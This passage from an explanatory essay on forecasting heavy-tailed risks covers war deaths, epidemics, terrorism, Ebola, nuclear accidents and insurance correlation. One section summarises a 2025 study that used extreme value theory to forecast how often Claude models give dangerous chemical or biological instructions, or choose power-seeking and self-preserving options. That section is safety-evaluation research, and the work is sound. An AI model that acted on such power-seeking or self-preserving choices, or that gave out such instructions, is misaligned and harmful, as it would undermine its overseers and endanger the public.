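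*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) applies a similar test to 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the exponent of the density was 1.53, which means an alpha of 0.53. The sizes were consistent with a power law, and the start dates were consistent with wars beginning at random at a constant rate of about one every 1.9 years.

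Clauset then counted the largest quarter of the wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten began in the 27 years from 1914 to 1939, but only five in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset kept the historical start dates and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one. If the post-war pattern continued, it would take roughly another hundred years to become statistically significant.

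A test that needs another century of data to detect a change cannot rule one out. Clauset accepts this, though the results do make a dramatic change less likely. The simulation also leaves out what else happened during the 64 quiet years, and this omission was central to Pinker's defence.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an essay by Taleb, Pinker denied having claimed that the mean size of wars had fallen. Pinker's book had noted that power laws fitted to war deaths often have no calculable mean. He described the Long Peace as a fact about the past and not a forecast, but considered luck an unlikely explanation for it. As evidence, he noted that wars between developed states had fallen almost to zero and conquest of territory had nearly vanished. Conscription had declined, as had military spending as a share of the economy, and developed states had stopped planning wars against one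 another. Scholars had noticed many of these changes decades earlier, so he argued that they were not invented afterward to explain a period of good luck.

This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on death tolls, but it mostly concerns how likely wars are to start and gives little information about how large a war between nuclear powers would be. Pinker acknowledged that the chance of war could have fallen while the damage from the worst imaginable war had risen, and that no single number could then settle whether the world was safer. Much of his dispute with Taleb is therefore about which of these quantities matters, though they also disagree about policy. Pinker warned that planning for every imaginable catastrophe had its own downsides, and gave the Iraq War as an example.

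Later researchers looked for changes without choosing a date in advance. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) first tested existing methods on artificial power-law data with one known change, and most failed to find it correctly. They then applied a combination that performed better to the historical data and found changes around 1910 and 1950, with others around the 1830s and 1994. By this measure, the first half of the twentieth century was unusually violent, but that does not establish a steady decline over centuries. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) analysed 95 interstate wars from the same database as Clauset and found that a change most likely occurred in 1950. But *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no evidence of decline in untransformed war sizes from 1816 to 2007.

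Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of database. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, object that the Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes early conflicts only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, so the nineteenth century looks more peaceful than it was. They used Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, and found that new wars became much less frequent after 1950. The evidence for this decline remained strong when they looked only at wars above the median size.

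This is the best evidence so far for a decline. If the distribution of sizes stays the same, halving the number of wars also halves the yearly chance of a catastrophic one. It is much harder to tell whether the distribution has stayed the same, because most wars above the median size are still far smaller than the world wars.

### Epidemics and the lognormal alternative

Cirillo and Taleb applied the same method to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The average toll was 4.9 million and the median only 76,000. Above a threshold of 200,000 deaths, they estimated a ξ of 1.62, or an alpha of 0.62. The shadow mean above that threshold was 20.1 million, compared with a recorded mean of 13.9 million. Across all 72 epidemics, the shadow mean was about 7 million, compared with the recorded 4.9 million.

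Only about 25 epidemics passed the threshold, and the standard error of ξ was 0.52. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6, which includes values below 1, where the mean is finite. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly varied each death toll by up to 20%, their estimate of ξ stayed above 1. This tests the effect of errors in the historical figures, but not the uncertainty from having so few large epidemics.

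The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the data and found that a lognormal distribution fits equally well. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he generated 72 artificial epidemics from a lognormal and ran the same tests on them. The mean-excess plot looked much like the real one. So did a plot of the largest toll as a share of the total, which Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of an infinite mean. That share should eventually shrink to zero if the mean is finite, but with a lognormal this heavy-tailed, it shrinks too slowly for 72 events to show it.

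The estimate of alpha also failed the stability check. It was 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and rose with the threshold, as it would if deaths followed a lognormal distribution. When Corral compared the two distributions directly, the power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths.

A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, but that mean can still be well above the recorded average. The lognormal that Corral fitted has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic. Capping deaths at 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020, lowers the mean to about 14 million, which is still nearly three times the recorded 4.9 million. The choice between a power law and a lognormal greatly affects the estimated chance of an epidemic that kills billions, but both distributions imply that the historical average is too low.

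### Changing conditions and units

All these methods assume that past events come from the same distribution as future ones, or that the analyst has corrected for the differences. This is a strong assumption for two thousand years of wars. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not have spread to Australia, but a modern war could spread worldwide. Other changes reduce deaths, such as better military medicine, which saves soldiers who would once have died of their wounds. Spagat and colleagues count this as part of the real decline in battle deaths. Critics of the decline argument reply that better medicine makes recent wars look smaller without making them less violent.

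Dividing war deaths by world population is one possible correction, but it approximates the risk to a randomly chosen person, which was Pinker's main concern. It doesn't measure a war's total harm, which stays the same however many people are alive elsewhere. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to world population.

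Kousky and Cooke found that American disaster deaths were heavy-tailed when measured per county but not per resident. An old record of deaths per county could understate future harm just because more people have since moved into the path of storms. Their data left out deaths from Hurricane Katrina, so the comparison is better evidence of how units affect the result than of how heavy the true tail is.

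### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem over a much shorter period. They may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, used extreme value theory to predict failures that a small test would probably miss.

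A count of failures is uninformative when the test produces none, so Jones and colleagues estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may still elicit that behaviour once in 10,000 attempts. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and took the ten highest scores in the test. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten points and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

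Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 22,000 chance of eliciting a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 150 chance. If *p* is that chance, −ln *p* is about 10 for the first and 5 for the second, so it halves when the number of queries rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, −ln *p* falls to 2.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.25 for the worst in 100,000, which are chances of about 8% and 29%. A developer who saw no failures in the first thousand answers could still expect one query in 100,000 to elicit a failure more than a quarter of the time.

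The main experiments tested whether Claude models from 2024 would provide instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared their method, which uses only the top ten test queries, with a lognormal model fitted to all of them.

| Result for the worst query | Extreme value method | Lognormal model |
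|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its advantage was larger for predictions of how often queries would pass a given elicitation probability. The average error was then about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the lognormal model, which fit the ordinary queries well but predicted the exceptional ones poorly.

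Another experiment tested whether different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal model. Forecasts are most useful when no instruction in the test has pushed the probability above one half, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a much smaller advantage. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

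The line is fitted to only ten points, so it depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The researchers drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, while real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, well short of the billions of queries a popular model receives. In an experiment on choosing which model should generate attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. The method predicts how likely a specified behaviour is, not how much harm it would do, so a developer would still need to estimate severity separately to calculate expected harm.

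## Which well-known comparisons by count fail, and which hold up?

Public arguments about risk often compare death tolls. Bathtubs have killed more Americans than terrorists have, ladders have killed more Americans than Ebola has, and coal has killed more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity. All three comparisons match the historical record, but they support very different conclusions about risk.

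### Terrorism and bathtubs

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have defended the bathtub comparison at length. The American figures in their *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018) depend heavily on whether they include 2001.

| Cause of death in the United States | Deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, 1970–2016 | 74 |
| Terrorism, 1970–2016 without 2001 | about 10 |
| Terrorism, 2001 alone | 2,982 |
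| Terrorism, 2002–2016 | 8 |
| Drowning in a bathtub, 2011 | 431 |
| Home appliances | 200 |

In the United States, terrorism kills fewer people per year on average than bathtubs do, whether or not 2001 is counted. Attacks as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 would have to happen about every seven years for the two to be equal. At that rate, the chance of seeing no more than one in 47 years would be about 1%, so attacks of that size almost certainly don't reverse the ranking. The ranking depends on the country, however. In Northern Ireland, terrorists killed about 1 person in 52,000 each year between 1970 and 2015, which is higher than the US rate of fatal industrial accidents.

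Mueller and Stewart argue that because terrorism kills few people, the United States spends too much on preventing it. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, they estimate that domestic spending rose by $75 billion a year after 2001. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they say the increase would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bombing to be justified. The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, says people tend to accept hazards that kill fewer than one person in 1 or 2 million a year. That limit concerns one person's chance of dying and ignores whether deaths come one at a time or thousands at once.

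Critics call this reasoning the "bathtub fallacy". They object that terrorism, unlike bathtub accidents, involves people who plan and learn, that its death toll may be low because security works, and that a few huge attacks account for most of the deaths. The columnist Janan Ganesh argued that a fiftyfold rise in bathroom deaths would not threaten civil order but a fiftyfold rise in terrorist attacks would. A writer at Lawfare, a website on national security law, agreed.

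Mueller and Stewart reply that most plotters are incompetent. The authorities stopped 97 of the 124 Islamist plots against the United States between the 2001 attacks and the end of 2017. Mueller and Stewart estimate that without those arrests, such plots might have killed 12 or 18 people a year instead of six. Their estimate is plausible for ordinary plots but is little help in judging the risk of a rare plot on the scale of the 2001 attacks, because one such success would kill more people than all the others combined.

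The reply about heavy tails is weaker because it relies on variation between years, which is different from a heavy tail. Tornado deaths can also vary twentyfold from year to year without preventing sensible analysis, but the deadliest American tornado on record killed 695 people, in 1925, and no one can direct a tornado at a more crowded place.

Mueller and Stewart's criticism of past forecasts of nuclear terrorism holds up better. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If he had been right, the chance of reaching 2018 without one would have been only 9%. But those eleven years are weak evidence against a 1% yearly chance, because at that rate the chance of no explosion would have been 90%.

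### How surprising was 11 September?

Mueller and Stewart describe the 2001 attacks as an extreme outlier. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) tested that idea using 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people in their data, and used the remaining attacks to estimate the probability of at least one event of that size.

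They drew thousands of random samples from the list, allowing the same attack to appear more than once in a sample. They fitted a tail to each sample, calculated the chance of an attack at least as large as New York's, and averaged the results. This accounts for uncertainty about the tail's slope. They repeated the procedure with different distributions to account for uncertainty about its shape.

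| Tail fitted to attacks | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, 10 or more deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

An event with an 11% to 35% chance of happening is not a freak event. The largest other attack in the data killed about 500 people, but the pattern of smaller attacks implied that one several times deadlier was possible. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, or some 40% of the toll of the September 11 attacks, is further evidence against treating 2001 as unique.

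International attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, were more dangerous than domestic ones, though a ranking by count would put domestic attacks first. International attacks made up 12% of the database. Their alpha was 0.93, compared with 1.4 for all attacks of ten or more deaths. Using international attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 48% chance of an attack as large as the one in New York.

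Frequency still matters. About 8% of terrorist attacks killed ten or more people, and this share stayed roughly constant even when the yearly number of attacks rose twentyfold. Clauset and Woodard therefore forecast the chance of another attack at least as deadly as 9/11 in 2012–2021 at 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000 and 64–94% with 10,000. As with wars, these forecasts assume that the severity distribution stays the same.

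The assumption that attacks are independent and come from one distribution is open to doubt, because attackers copy methods that work and governments respond to attacks. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, which introduced Clauset and Woodard's paper and several published responses, noted that the discussants had questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their model leaves out changes in technology and politics, and that their data reflect whatever prevention was in place at the time.

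Even so, their results don't overturn the bathtub ranking. A 30% chance over 40 years implies about one such attack every 113 years. With an alpha of 1.4, attacks above that size kill 3.5 times the threshold on average, or about 9,600 people, which gives an expected 85 deaths a year. This worldwide figure is well below the number of Americans who drown in bathtubs each year.

Mueller and Stewart are right that terrorism has killed fewer Americans than bathtubs have. Its expected deaths are probably lower too, unless terrorists obtain weapons far deadlier than those of 2001. But Mueller and Stewart are wrong to treat the 2001 attacks as an aberration. The ranking alone can't support their argument about spending, which also depends on how much harm each extra dollar prevents and whether that harm includes fear and political upheaval.

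### Ebola and ladders

In 2014, while Ebola was spreading through West Africa, commentators in the United States pointed out that Americans were more likely to die falling from a ladder. Ladder falls kill a few hundred Americans a year. American hospitals treated eleven Ebola patients during the epidemic, and two died.

Taleb objected that one person's fall doesn't cause anyone else to fall, while an Ebola patient can infect others. If 400 Americans a year die in independent falls, the chance that the toll doubles next year is less than 1 in 10⁶⁷. For a contagious disease, the total depends on R, the average number of people each patient infects. When R is below 1, one case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in all, which is two if R is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. When R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing. If R is 1.5, an outbreak that starts with one case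 produces about 3,300 new cases in the twentieth round of infection alone.

A small change in R, the average number of people each case infects, can make the difference between an outbreak of ten people and one of thousands, and a count taken early in an epidemic can't show which it will be. In the 38 years before the West African epidemic, the deadliest Ebola outbreak had killed 280 people. The West African epidemic killed more than 11,000, about forty times as many and several times the total for all earlier outbreaks.

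But the epidemic ended with far fewer cases than the worst projections. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by the following January if nothing changed. The whole epidemic had about 28,600 reported cases. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill or have died, so health workers can often bring R below 1 by isolating patients, tracing their contacts and making burials safer. When an infected traveller reached Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa, Nigeria stopped the outbreak after 20 cases and eight deaths. Another epidemic, in a conflict zone in eastern Congo between 2018 and 2020, killed about 2,300 people even though a vaccine was available.

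This record supports Taleb's objection to the comparison, but it does not show that any Ebola outbreak is likely to become a global catastrophe. Taleb has asked which cause we would suspect if we read that two billion people had suddenly died. Ebola is a better answer than ladders, but the question assumes the disaster has happened, so answering it does not tell us how probable such a disaster is. Estimating that probability requires evidence about transmission, as well as the epidemic data that Cirillo, Taleb and Corral disputed.

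The ladder comparison was accurate for an ordinary American deciding what to worry about in 2014. It was circular as an argument against a public response, since the American toll stayed low partly because doctors and governments responded. Commentators repeated the mistake in early 2020, when they noted that seasonal flu had killed more Americans than the new coronavirus. The World Health Organization later estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

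### Nuclear power and fossil fuels

Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03. Most of the deaths from fossil fuels come from air pollution, and the figures leave out deaths from climate change. The nuclear estimate includes the worst accidents on record, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

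Estimates of how many people Chernobyl will eventually kill vary widely, since most of the deaths are from cancers that nobody can trace to the accident. *The Other Report on Chernobyl* (2006) gives one of the higher estimates, 30,000 to 60,000 deaths. Using 60,000 would raise nuclear power's death rate to about 0.6 per terawatt-hour, still a fortieth of coal's and less than a quarter of gas's.

When engineers first tried to make such comparisons, they had hardly any operating record to use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, had about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) of American commercial experience, with no core melts. Norman Rasmussen's team therefore built its estimates from the failure rates of parts. Event trees traced what could follow an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, depending on whether each safety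 system worked. Fault trees gave the chance that each system would fail.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and estimated that most melts would kill nobody soon afterwards. For 100 reactors, it calculated that an accident would kill 1,000 or more people once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would in the United States. Explosions killed that many once in 120 years and fires once in 200.

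This comparison counted only deaths within about a year of the accident. Elsewhere, the study estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance per reactor would cause fewer than one early death but about 170 fatal cancers a year, or 5,100 over thirty years. With 100 reactors, such an accident would happen about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often as the meteorite comparison suggests. It would still be rarer than a fire or explosion that killed 1,000 people, but by a much smaller margin.

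The commission then asked a group of outside experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered the method sound but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure the study had greatly understated its margins of error. Data were scarce, and the study had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. On the other hand, the study gave operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency.

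The reviewers also criticised the executive summary, which contained the comparisons with meteorites and other hazards, for playing down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the commission later said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. An industry response, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, maintained that the results understated the risk by a factor of four at most and probably overstated it.

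### Did insurers know better?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a 1981 study of the premiums charged by insurers, who had money at stake. From those premiums, the study inferred a rate of about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, fifty times the government's estimate of one in 20,000. The paper concludes from a 1992 review of accident data that the insurers were more accurate.

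An estimate from 1973 is a better test of foresight than the 1981 study, which came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* cites former insurance commissioner Herbert Denenberg, who noted that insurers charged $1,000 for each million dollars of cover at the highest levels. About 58% of the premium was available to pay claims, which implied a chance of 0.00058, or about 1 in 1,700, per reactor-year of an accident costing at least $40 million.

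The claims from Three Mile Island came to $25 million. Using Denenberg's method, Wood found that insurers' implied rate for losses of that size was 1 in 1,060 reactor-years, while the government's *Reactor Safety Study* implied 1 in 33,000. The accident came after about 500 reactor-years. The chance of such an accident within that time was 38% at the insurers' rate and 1.5% at the government's. This is fairly strong evidence against the government's figure, though it comes from a single accident.

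The insurers never stated these probabilities, which are inferred from their premiums. A premium can include profit and a reward for taking on an unfamiliar risk, so the inferred rate may be higher than the one the insurers believed. They also refused to cover losses above $95 million, so their prices reveal little about the far tail.

Neither the insurers' estimate nor the government's matches the longer record. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. By this measure, the insurers' rate of 1 in 400 is 5 to 12 times too high, and the government's 1 in 20,000 is 4 to 10 times too low. However, the government's figure applied only to American reactor designs, and Chernobyl's design was very different.

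### Fewer accidents, larger losses

Nuclear accidents also show how a falling count can hide a tail that is getting heavier. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents and measured their cost in dollars. The number of accidents per reactor fell after Chernobyl, and accidents costing more than $20 million fell to about one a year worldwide. But after Three Mile Island, moderate losses had become less common and the tail heavier. Its alpha was about 0.55, which implies an infinite mean cost unless costs are capped.

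Fukushima accounted for 60% of all the damage in the data. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) argues that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", events even larger than the power law fitted to the others would predict. It suggests this happens because a release of radiation can run out of control once it passes a certain level. This explanation is physically plausible, but it is based on very few accidents.

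Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of a nuclear accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, or about one every 72 years on average. A decade without one would be weak evidence against that estimate, because the estimate implies an 87% chance of such a decade.

Cost is a less stable measure than deaths because it depends on decisions about evacuation, clean-up and compensation. People who had to leave the Fukushima area had received more than ¥11 trillion by late 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. That is about a tenth of a yen for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity the world has ever generated. With an alpha of 0.55, however, one future accident could raise that average several times over. Nuclear power's low death rate therefore doesn't show that its accidents cost little.

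### What separates the failures from the survivors?

A simple calculation shows how much harm a record could be missing. Suppose a source of risk could produce an event that kills *S* people, and no such event has happened in *T* years. If these events occur independently at a constant rate, a rate above 3/*T* would have produced at least one with 95% probability. This gives a rough upper limit:

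missing deaths per year ≤ 3*S*/*T*

For nuclear power, *S* can come from the worst accident in the *Reactor Safety Study*. According to figures collected by Wood, that accident would eventually kill about 58,000 people. Rough corrections by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, raise this to about 337,000. Reactors had generated about 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021, equal to 36 years at today's output, so *T* is 36. The values of *S* for terrorism and Ebola are only illustrations.

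| Comparison | Assumed worst event (deaths) | *T* in years | Upper limit on missing deaths per year | Extra deaths per year needed to reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism and bathtubs, US | 100,000 | 47 | 6,400 | 360 |
| Ebola and ladders, US | 1 million | 50 | 60,000 | about 400 |
| Nuclear and coal, world | 337,000 | 36 | 28,000 | 66,000 |
| Nuclear and gas, world | 337,000 | 36 | 28,000 | 7,500 |
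| Nuclear and gas, world | 58,000 | 36 | 4,800 | 7,500 |

Nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal even with the critics' figure for the worst accident. Its advantage over gas holds with the study's figure but is less certain with the critics' figure. For terrorism and Ebola, the record alone isn't enough to establish the ranking. The ranking may still be right, since the limit is far above any reasonable estimate, but defending it requires other evidence, such as how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon or how easily a virus spreads.

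A physical limit on severity keeps *S* small. A reactor contains a fixed amount of fuel, and a falling ladder can hit only a few people. Contagion can raise *S* to a large share of the population, and then no record of ordinary length is enough. In the Ebola example, fifty years of data could still understate deaths by up to 60,000 a year, and reducing that possible undercount to 400 a year would take 7,500 years without such an epidemic.

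Adversaries cause a different problem because they can change the rate, which the formula assumes is constant. If attackers obtain a new weapon or find a weakness in a city's defences, the quiet years before that no longer count towards *T*. The same is true of reactors if their designs, operators or surroundings change, although those changes are usually easier to foresee than a secret plot.

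## What happens when harms are correlated?

Two risks can have the same frequency and severity but very different worst years if the incidents from one of them happen together. Suppose two software products each have 2,000 customers, and every customer has a 5% chance per year of a failure that costs $10,000. Product C's failures happen separately, for unrelated reasons. Product D fails only when its developer sends out a faulty update, which happens about once in twenty years and affects every customer at once.

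Both products average 100 failures and $1 million in losses a year. C has more than about 123 failures only once in a century. D has no failures in 19 years out of 20 and 2,000 in the other, so a ten-year record of D has a 60% chance of showing none.

A single customer has no reason to prefer either product, since the chance of a failure is 5% with both. The difference matters to anyone who must deal with all the failures together, such as an insurer or a repair service. An incident count can also make D look much safer than C. A database that treats a faulty update as one event would record an average of 0.05 incidents a year for D and 100 for C.

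### How small correlations grow

Real losses are rarely as closely linked as D's. But even a correlation too small to detect can matter when there are many losses. Kousky and Cooke call such a correlation a micro-correlation. Their example is fires in Australia and floods in California, which seem unrelated but are linked by El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean.

Their formula shows how such links add up. Take two separate groups of *N* losses each, where *s*² is the average variance of a loss and *C* is the average covariance between two losses. (Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.) The correlation between the two group totals is

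N²C / (N s² + N(N − 1)C)

The numerator is the covariance between the two groups' totals. Each of the *N* losses in one group pairs with each of the *N* in the other, and every pair contributes *C*. The denominator is the variance of one total, which is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances. If *C* is above zero, the covariances increasingly outweigh the variances as *N* grows, and the correlation approaches 1.

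If all losses have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the totals of two separate groups of 100 losses have a correlation of 0.50. The correlation rises to 0.83 for groups of 500 and 0.99 for groups of 10,000. An insurer with 10,000 such losses would gain almost no diversification by buying a similar portfolio from a competitor.

Kousky and Cooke looked for this effect in American flood insurance claims. They drew 500 random pairs of counties, then 500 pairs of 100-county groups, and then 500 pairs of 500-county groups.

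| Counties in each group | Average correlation between groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.71 |

At the 5% significance level, 91% of the correlations between single counties were indistinguishable from zero. An analyst who checked counties two at a time would have concluded that most flood independently. When Kousky and Cooke replaced the claims with independent random numbers, the correlation did not grow with group size. Crop losses were more strongly correlated between counties, and groups of 100 were enough to produce a similar increase.

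The formula requires the average covariance divided by the average variance, not the average correlation of 0.04. The two are equal only if the counties have similar variances, and these counties' variances differ widely. Working backwards from 0.23 and 0.71 gives a ratio of roughly 0.003 to 0.005.

### What does correlation cost an insurer?

In another example from Kousky and Cooke, an insurer sells 10,000 policies. Each policyholder has a 1% chance per year of losing $10,000, so the expected loss is $100 per policy. The insurer must keep its annual chance of insolvency at or below 0.5%, the limit in the European rules then being drafted.

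If the losses are independent, total claims average $1 million with a standard deviation of $99,499. Under a normal distribution, claims stay within 2.576 standard deviations above the mean in 99.5% of years, so the insurer needs $1,256,292, or about $126 per policy. (The paper prints $225.63, but dividing the total by 10,000 gives $125.63.)

Now suppose every pair of policies has a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the total is

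N s² × (1 + (N − 1) × 0.1)

which is about a thousand times as large as before. The standard deviation rises to $3.15 million and the insurer needs $9.1 million, or $911 per policy. The expected loss is still $100.

Selling more policies would not solve the problem, because with a correlation of 0.1 the margin above the expected loss would stay at about $810 however many the insurer sold. If losses were independent, selling a million policies would cut the margin from $26 to under $3. By Kousky and Cooke's approximation, a homeowner with $20,000 would stop buying cover once the price passed about twice the expected loss. The insurer and the homeowner could therefore agree on a price if losses were independent, but not if they were correlated.

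The $911 is only an illustration. It is based on the insurer raising all the money from one year's premiums, although capital from investors might cost less. The normal distribution is also a poor fit, because with a standard deviation three times the mean, it implies a 37% chance that total claims will be less than zero.

The required sum also depends on how the correlation arises. In the next table, every row has an expected loss of $100 per policy, and the last two rows have a correlation of 0.1.

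| Pattern of claims | Claims in an ordinary year | Claims in a bad year | Funds needed per policy to meet the 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 100 | no separate bad years | $126 |
| Bad year about once in 11 years | 0 | about 1,090 | about $1,140 |
| Bad year once in 250 years | about 80 | about 5,065 | about $110 |

In the last row, the insurer can meet the limit with less money than if the claims were independent, because the disaster is too rare for the rule to cover. When the disaster happens, claims are about $51 million and the insurer has $1.1 million. Kousky and Cooke point out that such a rule gives insurers no reason to care how far losses exceed the limit. American policyholders have little reason to care either, since state guarantee funds pay the claims of insolvent insurers.

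### Tail dependence and copulas

Because a correlation of 0.1 can accompany such different disasters, analysts need to measure separately whether losses become extreme together. Tail dependence is the chance that one loss exceeds its *r*th percentile, given that the other exceeds its own, as *r* approaches 100. It is zero for independent losses.

A copula is the joint distribution of the losses' percentiles. It describes how losses move together without specifying how large they are, so an analyst can choose the severity distributions and the copula separately. Only the copula determines tail dependence, so light-tailed losses can have strong tail dependence and heavy-tailed losses can have none.

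Many models use the normal copula, which comes from the two-variable version of the bell curve and has zero tail dependence for any correlation below 1. The next table compares it with the Gumbel copula, which does have tail dependence. In the columns for these two copulas, the year with the larger loss of one kind also has the larger loss of the other kind in two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs of years.

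| The other loss exceeds its | Independent | Normal copula, correlation 0.5 | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 5% | 24% | 44% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 13% | 42% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1% | 5% | 41% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 41% |

The two copulas differ by a factor of less than two at the 95th percentile, where an analyst might have enough data to compare them. For a loss that happens once in a thousand years, they differ by a factor of about eight.

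In Florida, a river can flood without much wind, and a windy storm may bring too little rain to cause a flood, but a severe hurricane causes both kinds of damage. Kousky and Cooke compared wind claims paid by the state's own insurer with claims on the federal flood programme, by county and month, for 2002–2006. They ranked each set of claims by size and found many cases where wind and flood claims both ranked high in the same county and month.

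The plot is good evidence that severe wind and flood losses occurred together, but it does not measure how strongly they were linked. Kousky and Cooke did not estimate the tail dependence, and they left out cases with no damage. The five years also include the exceptional hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, which means many of the points in the corner come from the same few storms.

Hurricane Katrina linked losses that insurers normally treat as separate. Besides wind and flood damage, it led to large claims for cargo, floating casinos, cars, workers' injuries and life insurance. Financial crises can create similar links. Insurers sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. One such bond failed to meet an interest payment when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, although supporters had argued that these bonds would be unaffected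 by the rest of the market.

Adding losses together can also strengthen tail dependence. In a simulation, Kousky and Cooke used a Gumbel copula to give every loss a correlation of 0.1 with a hidden common factor. The correlation between two single losses was 0.02, too weak to see on a plot. Between totals of forty losses it was 0.40, and the extremes clearly clustered. With a normal copula, the correlation between totals of forty was still 0.31, but the extremes did not visibly cluster. In Florida's monthly flood claims, the clustering was faint between groups of five counties and much stronger between groups of thirty.

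### Why pooling fails when tails are very heavy

Pooling can fail even when losses are independent. Insurance replaces each member's own loss with a share of everyone's, which is safer as long as the average loss is more predictable than a single loss. But totals keep a heavy tail when alpha is low, as Kousky and Cooke's grouping test showed.

The principle of a single big jump shows how much pooling helps. For a large threshold *x*, the average of *N* independent Pareto losses usually exceeds *x* because one of them exceeds *Nx*. The chance of this is approximately

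N × P(X > Nx) = N^(1 − α) × P(X > x)

so pooling multiplies each member's chance of an extreme loss by N^(1 − α).

| Alpha | Effect of pooling 100 losses on the chance of an extreme loss per member |
|---|---|
| 3 | divides it by 10,000 |
| 2 | divides it by 100 |
| 1.1 | reduces it by 37% |
| 1 | leaves it unchanged |
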